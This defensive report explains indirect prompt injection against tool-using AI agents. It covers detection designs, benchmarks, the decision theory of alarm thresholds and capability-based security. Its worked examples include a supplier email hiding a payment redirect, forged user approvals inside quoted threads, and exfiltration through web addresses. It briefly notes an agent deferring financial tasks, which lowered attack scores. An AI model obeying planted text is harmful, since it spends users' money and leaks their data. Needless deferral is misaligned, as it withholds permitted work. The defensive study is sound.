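# Should manipulation detection depend on what actions an agent can actually take?

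## How text can manipulate an agent, and two ways to check for it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as functions that search a mailbox, open a web page, run a command or transfer money. It reads the results and chooses the next step. Much of what the tools return comes from strangers, since anyone can send an email and many people can edit a web page, a shared file or a product review. An indirect prompt injection ("injection" for short) is text planted in such material to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. This report does not cover AI that manipulates people.

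Developers can check for injections by judging the incoming text alone, which makes an instruction to pay an invoice equally suspicious wherever it appears. Or they can judge the risk in light of what the agent is able to do, so that the same instruction is a high risk for an agent with access to a bank account and a fairly low one for an agent without it.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and most agents follow the same pattern:

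1. The user makes a request. The program around the model puts it into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The program sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular function with particular arguments. At this point the call is only a pending action.
3. The program runs the function and appends the result to the prompt.
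4. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model, which again either answers or asks for another tool.

The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting a tool. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page the agent read early on stays in the input until the program shortens a conversation that has grown too long. An injection in that page can therefore take effect many steps after the agent reads it.

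### Why planted text works

Older software has a similar problem, but with a known fix. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine always treats the form's contents as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such fix. A model predicts the next token (roughly, the next word fragment) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may do so.

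Developers wrap each part of the prompt in tags that identify it as the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool, and they train models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these tags. They built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and trained them on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they wrapped an entire conversation in user tags. Style overrode the tags in passages written like a model's reasoning, which still registered as the model's own reasoning at 85% and as user text at only 2%.

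In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70% where they measured the most. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues planted forged reasoning, then reworded it to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic style. Attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Probes need access to a model's internals, so the first part of this evidence comes from open models, but it fits what David C says about models in general. The program running the loop has a definite record of which text came from a tool, because it put that text there. This record of where data came from, called provenance, matters for defence because the model receives the same information as a tag and may not act on it.

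An injection can also look like ordinary text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads as a dull follow-up about restructuring materials, with action items, but partway through it says that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing.

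### One email and three assistants

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's new mail. One message appears to come from a supplier. Hidden text below the visible part says that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the assistant should describe invoice 2217 as approved, forward the latest contract to an outside address, and pay the invoice into the new account. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes this kind of attack, with hidden text that tells the agent to delete files. The user in that case made no mistake, since fetching mail and asking for a summary are routine.

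The same message now reaches three versions of the assistant.

The summary-only assistant can only read mail and write to its user. If the model follows the planted text, the contract stays where it is and no money moves, but the summary lists invoice 2217 as approved and due. The user may then pay it by hand. Greshake and colleagues count manipulated summaries as a threat in their own right, because people tend to trust a confident summary more than the original message. The planted text can therefore still cause harm, but only if the user is fooled too.

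The mail-sending assistant can also forward the contract to a stranger. A backup does not help then, because nobody can recall the document. The assistant could also send the planted text to the user's contacts, whose own assistants would read it. Greshake and colleagues describe this as a worm.

The invoice-paying assistant can do all of that and transfer the money too.

Security engineers describe such cases in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a channel through which an outsider can influence the agent, and a sink is an action through which that influence can do harm. All three setups have the same source and differ only in their sinks.

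An agent may also be able to do things it isn't authorised to do, meaning things the user or operator hasn't permitted. The invoice-paying assistant can make payments, but the user asked for a summary, so nobody authorised this one. An attacker who gets the assistant to pay is using the user's authority, and security engineers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy. A lack of authorisation is sometimes harder to spot. If the user had asked the assistant to pay this week's supplier invoices, reading payment details out of emails would be part of the job, and the only thing wrong with the transfer would be the account number.

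### What each check has to go on

Context-free screening evaluates incoming text by its content alone. It runs between steps 3 and 4 of the loop, after a tool returns a result and before the model reads it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes the usual form as a small classifier that scores every tool output, and calls it the easiest defence to deploy because neither the agent nor the model has to change. If the classifier flags the text, the program can drop it, stop the task and ask a person, or, more mildly, let the text through with a warning. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses the warning approach in its auto mode, where a scanner that detects a possible hijacking attempt adds a note telling the agent to treat the content as suspect.

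This kind of screen gives the supplier's message the same score in all three setups. That makes it simple to build and reuse, but it also means the screen has to tell the planted message apart from real supplier emails, which regularly ask for payment and sometimes announce new bank details. OpenAI argues that for well-made attacks this becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In the running example, I would say the lie is about who owns the account, which the email's text cannot settle.

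Action-conditioned assessment evaluates risk based on the agent's permissions, its tools and the action it is about to take. It runs between steps 2 and 3, after the model requests a tool call and before the program runs it. The check receives the pending call with its arguments and usually the user's request, and some versions also receive the text the agent has read. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a developer toolkit, describes a check that uses a language model to decide whether each requested function fits the user's goal. For the mail-sending assistant, such a check would compare the user's request for a summary with a pending email that sends a contract to an unknown address, which is a clear mismatch however well the planted text was worded.

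When a check raises an alarm, the program can block the call or ask a person. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT's agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, a mechanism either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. People who see many prompts stop reading them, so UT Austin recommends basing the level of scrutiny on what the agent is about to do. It suggests letting the agent read project files freely, asking before it publishes anything, and turning off network uploads by default.

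Unlike screening, this kind of check does not cover the summary-only assistant. That assistant makes no consequential tool call, so a false summary passes unless something also examines the final answer.

Real systems often use both checks. Anthropic's auto mode has one layer for what Claude reads and another for what it does, and OpenAI's toolkit checks both tool calls and their results. Liu tested an intermediate design, in which language models received the user's request and a tool output but no pending action. Checks differ in how much context they get, and testing a check with one amount of context doesn't show how it would perform with another.

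Another option is to limit the agent's authority in advance, so that safety depends less on judging the text. If the assistant that reads strangers' mail has no payment tool, the planted instruction cannot move money, even if nothing recognises it. This applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the authority its current task needs. David C relays a simple version from an online exchange between two developers, which is that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whichever party's text it is processing. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) works through ten applications built along these lines, including an email and calendar assistant. Developers can also cap the agent's spending or run it in a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and programs it can reach. However, a user who wants invoices paid still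 has to give some agent or program the payment tool.

| | Information used | When it acts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free screening | The incoming text | Before the model reads a tool result | Drop the text, add a warning, or stop and ask a person |
| Action-conditioned assessment | The pending call, permissions and usually the user's request | Before a tool call runs | Block the call, ask a person, or send the agent back to try another way |
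| Limiting authority | The task and the tools it needs | Before the agent reads untrusted text | None needed: the action is unavailable |

### The benchmarks

Much of the experimental evidence rests on four public collections of test cases.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, simulates four environments (office software, Slack, travel booking and banking) with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. The agent works through several tool calls, and some of the results contain an injection. Ordinary code then compares the environment before and after to check, for example, whether the appointment was added to the calendar and whether the money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because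 an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs in version 1.2.1 of *AgentDojo*, with all of the growth in the office environment.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues at the University of Illinois, 2024) is simpler. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. Each case starts after the agent has received the poisoned tool result, and tests what the agent does next. Thirty of the attacker instructions aim to do direct harm, such as unlocking a front door, and count as successful if the agent calls the harmful tool. The other 32 aim to steal data, which requires the agent to both retrieve the data and send it to the attacker. Some of the instructions read like everyday requests, such as one to transfer $3,000 for the monthly mortgage payment.

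BIPIA, a benchmark from Microsoft and two universities, has no tool calls. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 malicious instructions and inserted them at the beginning, middle or end of the material for five text tasks (answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, plus summarising). The test set has 86,250 prompts. An attack succeeds if the model's answer shows that it followed the instruction, as determined by a mixture of fixed rules, language detection and a judging model. Because BIPIA tests only text answers, it resembles the summary-only assistant, and applying its results to the invoice-paying one requires some care.

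τ-bench contains no attacks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, at the company Sierra, wrote 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and its replies contain the required information. For research on injections its main use is as a supply of harmless activity, on which any alarm is a false one. It has flaws: Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, lists known problems of grading or wording in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Sierra has since corrected many of its tasks.

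All four date from before 2025, and the scores that models got on them then are out of date. GPT-4 followed 24% of InjecAgent's attacks. GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks, while its 2026 successor, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, reports about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. On AgentDojo, *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports trials in which no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, partly because the model often put off financial actions when it lacked details. A low attack success rate can therefore also reflect an agent that does less. *AgentDyn* (2026) suggests that AgentDojo has become too easy to show the limits of current defences. One defended model completed roughly 80% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, but 53.4% of AgentDyn's.

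The collections are still useful for testing checks. For example, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench without any language model, which produced tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted InjecAgent's instructions in τ-bench's product names.

### The measures

Four rates recur in these experiments, and an invented example shows how they are related. An assistant handles 100 requests and reads ten harmless messages for each, 1,000 in total. An attacker adds one message containing an injection to each of ten requests. A screen removes every message it flags.

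- The screen flags eight of the ten injections, so its detection rate is 80%.
- It also flags ten of the 1,000 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 1%.
- Two injections reach the agent, which carries out one of them. The attack success rate is one in ten, or 10%.
- Ten requests fail because the screen dropped a message the agent needed, and the agent bungles five others on its own. Utility, the share of legitimate tasks completed, is 85%.

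With a false-positive rate of 1%, the user loses about a tenth of the requests, because the screen checks ten texts per request and can raise a false alarm on each. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate *f*, a task that involves *n* harmless texts triggers at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, this is 9.6% for ten texts and 39% for fifty. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm, so the developer can always detect more manipulation by accepting more false alarms. Liu therefore compares detectors by their detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%.

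A screen's detection rate is a share of all injections, but the rate for a check on pending actions is a share of only the injections that the agent has started to follow (one, in the example). An 80% rate for a screen is therefore not equivalent to an 80% rate for an action check, and a fair comparison has to use attack success and utility for the whole system. Even these measures leave out the size of the harm, because a misleading summary and a $40,000 payment each count as one successful attack.

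## What should change with the agent's powers, according to decision theory

Decision theory weighs each possible mistake by how much harm it would do. The agent's powers mainly affect how much suspicion justifies stepping in and which response fits. They have some effect on how likely an attack is, but hardly any on whether a text counts as manipulation, which depends on what the user authorised.

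### Whether the text is manipulation

Suppose an assistant reads the same line, "Forward this to accounting", in three emails. In the first case, the user has asked the assistant to send each of the day's invoices to the right department, so the line is a useful note, and an assistant that ignores it does the job badly. In the second, the user has asked only for a summary, so the assistant should mention the request and leave the forwarding to the user. In the third, a stranger wrote the line hoping that the assistant would obey it unasked, which makes it an injection.

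*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) connects this to contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In that theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. The paper applies the same five parameters to an agent's actions, with the user's delegation as the terms.

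One study used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. One version claims that company policy has already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other only mentions that an automated reply would be fine. The correct behaviour depends only on the user's request. The assistant should reply to both versions if the user asked it to confirm receipt, and to neither if the user asked for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, replied in more than 97% of cases where the user had permitted it, but also in about half of the cases where the user had not.

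Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave the emails alone to two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a widely used injection classifier, and measured how well each separated the false claims of authority from the neutral clauses. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. The test is difficult for the classifiers because neither kind of clause contains the "ignore all instructions" language they were built to detect, but a competent attacker would avoid that language too.

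An instruction to wire money to a thief is an attempted theft whether or not the assistant that receives it has a payment tool. So someone labelling examples for a detector needs to know what the user asked for, but usually doesn't need to know which tools the assistant has.

### How likely an attack is

An agent's permissions can affect who sends it email, though they can't change the words of an email that has already arrived. An agent known to pay invoices will probably attract more forged ones than an assistant that only summarises, because a thief gains little from deceiving the assistant. The effect is weaker when attackers send the same text to thousands of addresses without knowing what reads it.

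The action an agent is about to take is usually better evidence of manipulation than its permissions are. Suppose that one tool result in 1,000 contains an injection, and that one injection in ten makes the agent request a payment nobody asked for. Suppose also that the agent makes the same mistake by itself after one harmless result in 10,000. Out of 100,000 tool results, about ten such requests then come from injections and ten from ordinary mistakes. The request therefore raises the probability of an injection from 0.1% to about 50%. The payment should not go through in either case, so the check doesn't have to distinguish the two.

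This evidence mostly disappears when the user did ask for payments, since the account number may then be the only thing wrong.

### How much suspicion justifies stepping in

Let *p* be the probability that a tool result contains an injection and *C* the cost of interrupting harmless work. Let *q* be the chance that an injection succeeds if nobody steps in, and *L* the loss if it does. Stepping in has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, since the interruption is wasted only if the text was harmless. Letting the agent continue has an expected cost of *pqL*. Stepping in is therefore cheaper when

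*pqL* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *qL*).

This rule assumes that stepping in always prevents the loss and that a correct decision costs nothing. It is a special case of a rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) for classifiers whose mistakes have unequal costs. Elkan's rule is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost, even if another label is more probable. With two labels, the threshold depends only on a ratio, here *qL* to *C*, so doubling both doesn't change it.

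In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. He assumes that refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it exceeds about 2.1%. The threshold never falls below about 2%, however large the payment, because the bank's earnings on legitimate payments also grow with their size. Similarly, for an agent, asking a user to confirm a payment takes about the same time whatever the amount, but blocking a legitimate $500,000 payment may cost much more than blocking a small one.

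*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a threshold of the same form, *d*/(*r* + *d*), for agents that may be about to fail at a task. Here *r* is the rate at which an intervention rescues failing runs, and *d* is the rate at which it makes otherwise successful runs fail. The paper recommends estimating both with a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. Without a pilot, the harm from interrupting an agent is easy to underestimate, because it includes failures on tasks the agent would have finished correctly if left alone.

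### Rare attacks and false alarms

The probability *p* is lower than a good detector's scores might suggest. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a paper on software that watches computer networks for intruders, gives the example of a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms will be false. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms will be false. Harmless records are so much more common that the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate.

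The same arithmetic applies to tool results. The costs and base rate in this example are invented, but the detector performs about as well as the best one in Liu's AgentDojo tests. Of 100,000 tool results, 100 contain an injection. The detector catches 82 of these and, at a false-positive rate of 1%, also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless results. The probability that a flagged result is an injection is therefore about 7.6% (82/1,081), compared with about 0.018% (18/98,919) for an unflagged result.

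Suppose an interruption costs $2 of someone's time, and an injection aimed at a payment succeeds one time in ten. The last three columns give the total cost over all 100,000 results for an agent that ignores the flags, one that stops only on flags, and one that stops every time.

| What the agent can do | *qL* | Threshold | Never stop | Stop on flags | Always stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a summary | $1 | 67% | $100 | $2,016 | $199,800 |
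| Pay $5,000 | $500 | 0.4% | $50,000 | $10,998 | $199,800 |
| Pay $500,000 | $50,000 | 0.004% | $5,000,000 | $901,998 | $199,800 |

A flag should stop the $5,000 payment, since the 7.6% chance of an attack is well above the 0.4% threshold, but it should not stop the summary. The $500,000 payment needs a check even without a flag, because the 0.018% chance of an attack is more than four times its threshold. With this detector and these costs, a flag changes the right decision only when *qL* is between about $24 and $11,000, though a better detector would widen that range. Below the range, false alarms cost more than the attacks, and above it the agent should stop even without a flag.

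The value of *q* depends on when the check runs. Before the agent reads the text, an injection may still fail, which is why the example uses 0.1. Once a manipulated agent has requested the payment, the injection has worked, so *q* is close to 1. The threshold for the $5,000 payment then falls to 0.04%.

Axelsson would probably object to acting on alarms that are 92% false. He cites research on operators in power stations and paper mills which suggests that most people stop trusting an alarm well before that point. The formula assumes that whoever gets the alarm checks it, but people who review an agent's approval prompts often don't. If a reviewer catches only half of the attacks, stepping in saves half as much, and the threshold for the $5,000 payment doubles to about 0.8%. A flag with a 7.6% chance of being a real attack is still above that threshold, but stepping in saves nothing if the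 reviewer has stopped reading the prompts.

Taking the action into account reduces the number of alarms. If one tool result in fifty comes just before a payment, and only those results can interrupt the reviewer, the reviewer sees about 22 flags instead of 1,081. This alone doesn't change the share of flags that are false. To lower that share, the check also has to use evidence in the pending action, such as the fact that the user never requested the payment.

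### Which response fits

Developers have more options than the two considered so far, stopping and carrying on. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, compares eight: allow, warn, inspect the policy, restrict the scope of the operation, ask for clarification, request approval, block, and escalate. Its rule is to pick the least burdensome option that prevents the harm.

Each option has its own *C*, and so its own threshold. In the example, a $2 interruption was not worth it for a flagged summary. A label beside the invoice saying that the details come from an unverified email might take two cents' worth of the reader's attention. The threshold would be 0.02/1.02, or about 2%, if the label always worked, and about 4% if it worked half the time. The flag's 7.6% probability would justify the label in either case. So the same flag should trigger a warning from the assistant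 that only summarizes and stop the one that can pay invoices.

Network security has used this reasoning for a long time. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues compare the damage an attack could do with the cost of responding, and recommend logging the attack without responding if the response would cost more. They estimate damage by multiplying a base figure for each type of attack by the importance of its target. The same technique for shutting down a service scores 150 points of damage against a firewall and 60 against a Unix workstation.

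*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when an agent is deciding whether to act on a fact it stored earlier, rising stakes can move the best decision from proceeding to verifying, and then to declining without verifying, even if the stored fact stays the same. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can use a shipping address saved sixty days ago to send routine printed documents without checking it, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

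The last step is surprising, and follows from the fact that checks make mistakes. Suppose there is a 7.6% chance that the account number on an invoice is false. A phone call to the supplier gives the right answer 95% of the time, and leaving the invoice unpaid for now costs $50. If the call confirms the number, Bayes' rule puts the remaining chance that it is false at

(0.076 × 0.05) / (0.924 × 0.95 + 0.076 × 0.05) ≈ 0.43%.

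If a wrong payment would lose more than about $11,600, the expected loss from that remaining risk is more than $50. The agent should then hold the payment even after a reassuring call, so there is no point in calling. A large payment needs a more reliable check than a small one, and the agent should decline if no such check is available. If the check is perfect, verifying can remain the best choice however high the stakes.

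Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle and compared it with a fixed policy that received the same inputs, using 640 simulated cases in ToolSandbox, a test environment for agents that use tools. The gate used 34% less verification and let through 44% of actions, compared with 39% for the fixed policy. Neither let through any action that counted as harmful. In a second environment, AppWorld, the gate used 21% less verification, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks. Most of the errors in these tests came from outdated memories, so the results are better evidence about reducing verification than about resisting an attacker.

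### Harm that a check on actions can miss

The main argument for judging text regardless of the agent's tools is that some harms, such as a false summary, don't look like actions. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), another injection benchmark, counts misleading information and distorted recommendations as harm, alongside financial loss and the destruction of data. A check that looks for dangerous actions can miss these harms. In the BIPIA part of his study, Liu gave a language model the user's request and the incoming text, with instructions that focused on actions. The model caught 69% and 61% of two kinds of code attack but only 1% of the injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu did not try other instructions, so the low rate may be due to their wording.

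Treating the assistant's answer as an action with its own loss meets this objection. The $1 in the example was a guess, and the right figure depends on what users do with the summary. Suppose an injection makes the assistant list a false $5,000 invoice as approved one time in ten. If more than about one user in twenty would then pay it by hand, *qL* exceeds $24 and the flag should stop the summary as well. A summary that a finance department uses to approve payments should get almost as much protection as the payment tool.

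Harm can also be delayed. The summary-only assistant might save a note that the supplier has a new bank account, and the invoice-paying assistant might read it a week later. Saving the note does no immediate harm, but by the time the second assistant reads it, a stranger's claim looks like the company's own record. A direct handover has the same problem, because the more powerful agent receives the request from another agent it has reason to trust.

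Checking the payment just before it happens catches some of this, provided the claim's provenance has survived. Wang and colleagues preserve it by attaching a source and a date to each stored fact. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, go further and let only trusted steps, such as a confirmation by the user, establish that an action is authorised. Their defence collapsed when they allowed injected text to forge that confirmation. If the provenance may be lost, the developer should set *L* for the first assistant according to the most powerful agent that can read its notes. An assistant with no dangerous tools of its own may then need strict screening.

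A third difficulty is that permissions are often wider than they look. An agent can use a seemingly read-only tool that fetches web pages to send part of a contract to whoever runs the server, by putting the text in the web address. Iyer and Babu concede that their method, which sorts tools into risk tiers, can't prevent harm from a wrong label. They add that tools that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Underestimating the risk can cost much more than overestimating it. If a developer believes that *qL* is $1 when it is really $500, each flag the agent ignores costs about $38 on average, while stopping would have cost less than $2. When in doubt, Iyer and Babu assign the higher tier. It is also safer to judge an agent's powers by what its passwords and network access allow than by the names of its tools.

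Finally, it is useful to detect attacks even when they fail. An injection that fails against the summary-only assistant still shows that somebody is trying, and the same sender may write to the invoice-paying assistant next. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarise emails containing 4,300 human-written injections and to report anything suspicious. Neither model sent any of the emails the attackers wanted, so judged by their actions alone, the two were equally safe. But Llama 3.3 70B reported 89.8% of the injections, while SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist them, reported 54.6%.

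This is a good reason to screen everything but a weak reason to interrupt everything. Writing a line in a log takes almost no resources, so the threshold for logging is very low, even for an agent that can do no harm. Lee and colleagues treat network scans this way, scoring their damage at 2 points and a response at 5 to 7. The log can then raise the estimate of *p* for the sender's next message, wherever it goes.

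### Why more context can hurt a real judge

It seems obvious that a judge who also knows the user's request, the permissions and the pending action should do better than one who sees only the text. For an ideal judge there is a proof, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain it with an analogy about taxes. Suppose a government wants its citizens' total income after tax to be as high as possible. Picking the best tax system for each state separately can't do worse than picking a single system for the whole country, since the government could always pick the same system everywhere. In the same way, a judge who learns something can choose the best decision for each thing they might learn, and can always ignore it. If *s* stands for the possible situations, *e* for the possible pieces of evidence, *a* for the available decisions and *u*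 for how good the result is, then

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(*s*, *e*) *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ P(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

The left side is the expected result of looking first, and the right side is the expected result of deciding now. In the worked example, the best policy for $5,000 payments without a detector is never to stop, which costs $50,000. Using the detector's flags lowers this to about $11,000. For summaries and $500,000 payments, an ideal judge would do the same thing with or without a flag, so the flags neither help nor hurt.

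The proof assumes that looking is free, that it doesn't change the facts on which the result depends, and that the judge is certain of updating correctly on whatever they learn. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that someone without this certainty can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. In Neth's example, a charming stranger at a racetrack offers an opinion on which horse will win. An ideal gambler loses nothing by listening, since they can give the opinion exactly the weight it deserves, but a gambler who might be fooled can have good reason to walk away.

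Neth also mentions in a footnote that Good's argument fails when one person decides what another should learn. A developer is in this position when choosing what a judge model will read. The developer may know that the user's request is relevant and still have reason to doubt that the model will use it well.

Liu's tests show that extra information can hurt a particular classifier. Sheltron, a small classifier, has an input for the user's goal. Adding the goal improved its overall ranking of harmful and harmless texts on AgentDojo, but at a false-positive rate of 1% its detection rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. On τ-bench, its false-positive rate at the default setting rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's developers never documented this use of the input, and the model may not have been trained for it. Larger models may handle the extra information better.

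An attacker can also write some of the context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails to an assistant whose user had authorised it only to read, and revise them after each failure. The original emails made the assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, send a reply in 0.67% of cases. The revised emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread, which the assistant mistook for the user's permission. A judge that reads the same thread to learn what the user wanted can be fooled by the same forgery.

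Genuine history did help in another experiment, where the user delegated a narrow set of tasks and a colleague later asked for something outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time with no history, and 7.0% after seeing earlier requests that stayed within the limits. For GPT-5.4 the rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who can shape those early exchanges could make a later request look normal. So it matters who could have written each piece of context. The program running the agent can supply the user's request and the permissions directly, but a stranger may have written a quoted thread. The pending call falls in between, since the program records it accurately but an attacker may have influenced its arguments.

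Even an ideal judge can lack the evidence to tell a genuine request from an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian imagine two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the department head really did approve a refund, and in the other, an attacker made up the approval. Any policy must issue the refund with the same probability in both, so a policy that blocks more attacks also blocks more genuine refunds. Whether an agent faces such a pair depends on what it can verify, so their proof doesn't establish that every agent does. An agent that does face one can't tell the two situations apart by rereading the email. It can weigh the size of the refund against the harm from delay, or it can look for evidence that the attacker doesn't control, such as by calling the department head on a number already on file.

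## Capability-based security: limiting authority instead of recognising attacks

When an agent can't tell a real approval from a forged one, a developer can still limit what the agent can do with either. Operating system designers have worked on this since the 1960s, when many users began sharing one computer and each needed protection from the others' programs. Their methods don't require anyone to recognise an attack. Two designs from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, apply these methods to AI agents by recording where data came from and checking that record before an agent acts on the data.

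### Names and rights

On most computers, a program asks for a file by name, and the operating system separately checks whether the program may open it. A capability combines the name with the right to open the file. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to use the object named on it.

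In a design from the mid-1960s, the supervisor (the part of the system that controls all other programs) kept a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a block of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read or write to it. A computation referred to an object by its position in the list, so it could not refer to anything that wasn't listed.

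Saltzer and Schroeder recommend least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs. This limits the damage from honest mistakes as well as from attacks. They also argue that a system should refuse access by default and list the conditions for granting it. If that list is wrong, the system usually blocks something legitimate and the user complains. A detector that looks for known attacks works from a list of prohibitions instead, so a mistake in its list lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

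### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics to a file in SYSX called STAT, so that the company could see which language features people used. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

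The directory also contained a file called BILL, which held the company's billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to files in the directory. It could refuse to write to BILL, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever the company added another.

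Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. This would have protected the billing file, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they included fourteen "ands" and "ors".

He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. The user gave it the right to write to the user's files, and the licence gave it the right to write to SYSX. When it asked to open a file, it had no way to specify which right it meant to use.

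In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. The compiler would use each only for its own purpose. A user without a capability for BILL couldn't pass one to the compiler, and typing "BILL" would have no effect because the compiler would no longer accept file names. The attack would fail without anyone having to inspect file names or suspect the user, because the compiler could write the user's output only to places where the user already had the right to write.

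### Where the comparison with an agent holds

The invoice-paying assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the user's authority to make payments, and it takes an account number from an email. Anyone can write down an account number, just as anyone can write down a file name. The bank receives a valid request from a program with the right to pay, so it makes the payment.

Part of Hardy's remedy carries over. A developer could replace the payment tool with one that accepts only a reference to an entry in the company's supplier records. The program around the model would create these references, and the tool would reject any others. A stranger could put any account number in an email but couldn't produce a reference to an account the company had never approved. This would stop the payment to the thief even if the user had asked the assistant to pay invoices, in which case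 a monitor would have little evidence of an attack.

An important difference is that text a language model reads can change which action it chooses, whereas Tymshare's compiler was correct code that always put statistics in one place and debugging output in another. If the assistant holds references to fifty suppliers, an injection can make it pay the wrong one, and the payment tool will accept the reference because it is genuine. Capabilities limit the damage an injection can do, but they don't keep the model on its task.

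It is also harder to decide what authority an agent needs. A programmer knows a compiler's job in advance and can list the files it uses, but someone who asks an assistant to deal with the week's email may want it to reply, forward, delete or make payments. A developer can withhold tools or grant them according to risk, but a person or system first has to work out what the request involves.

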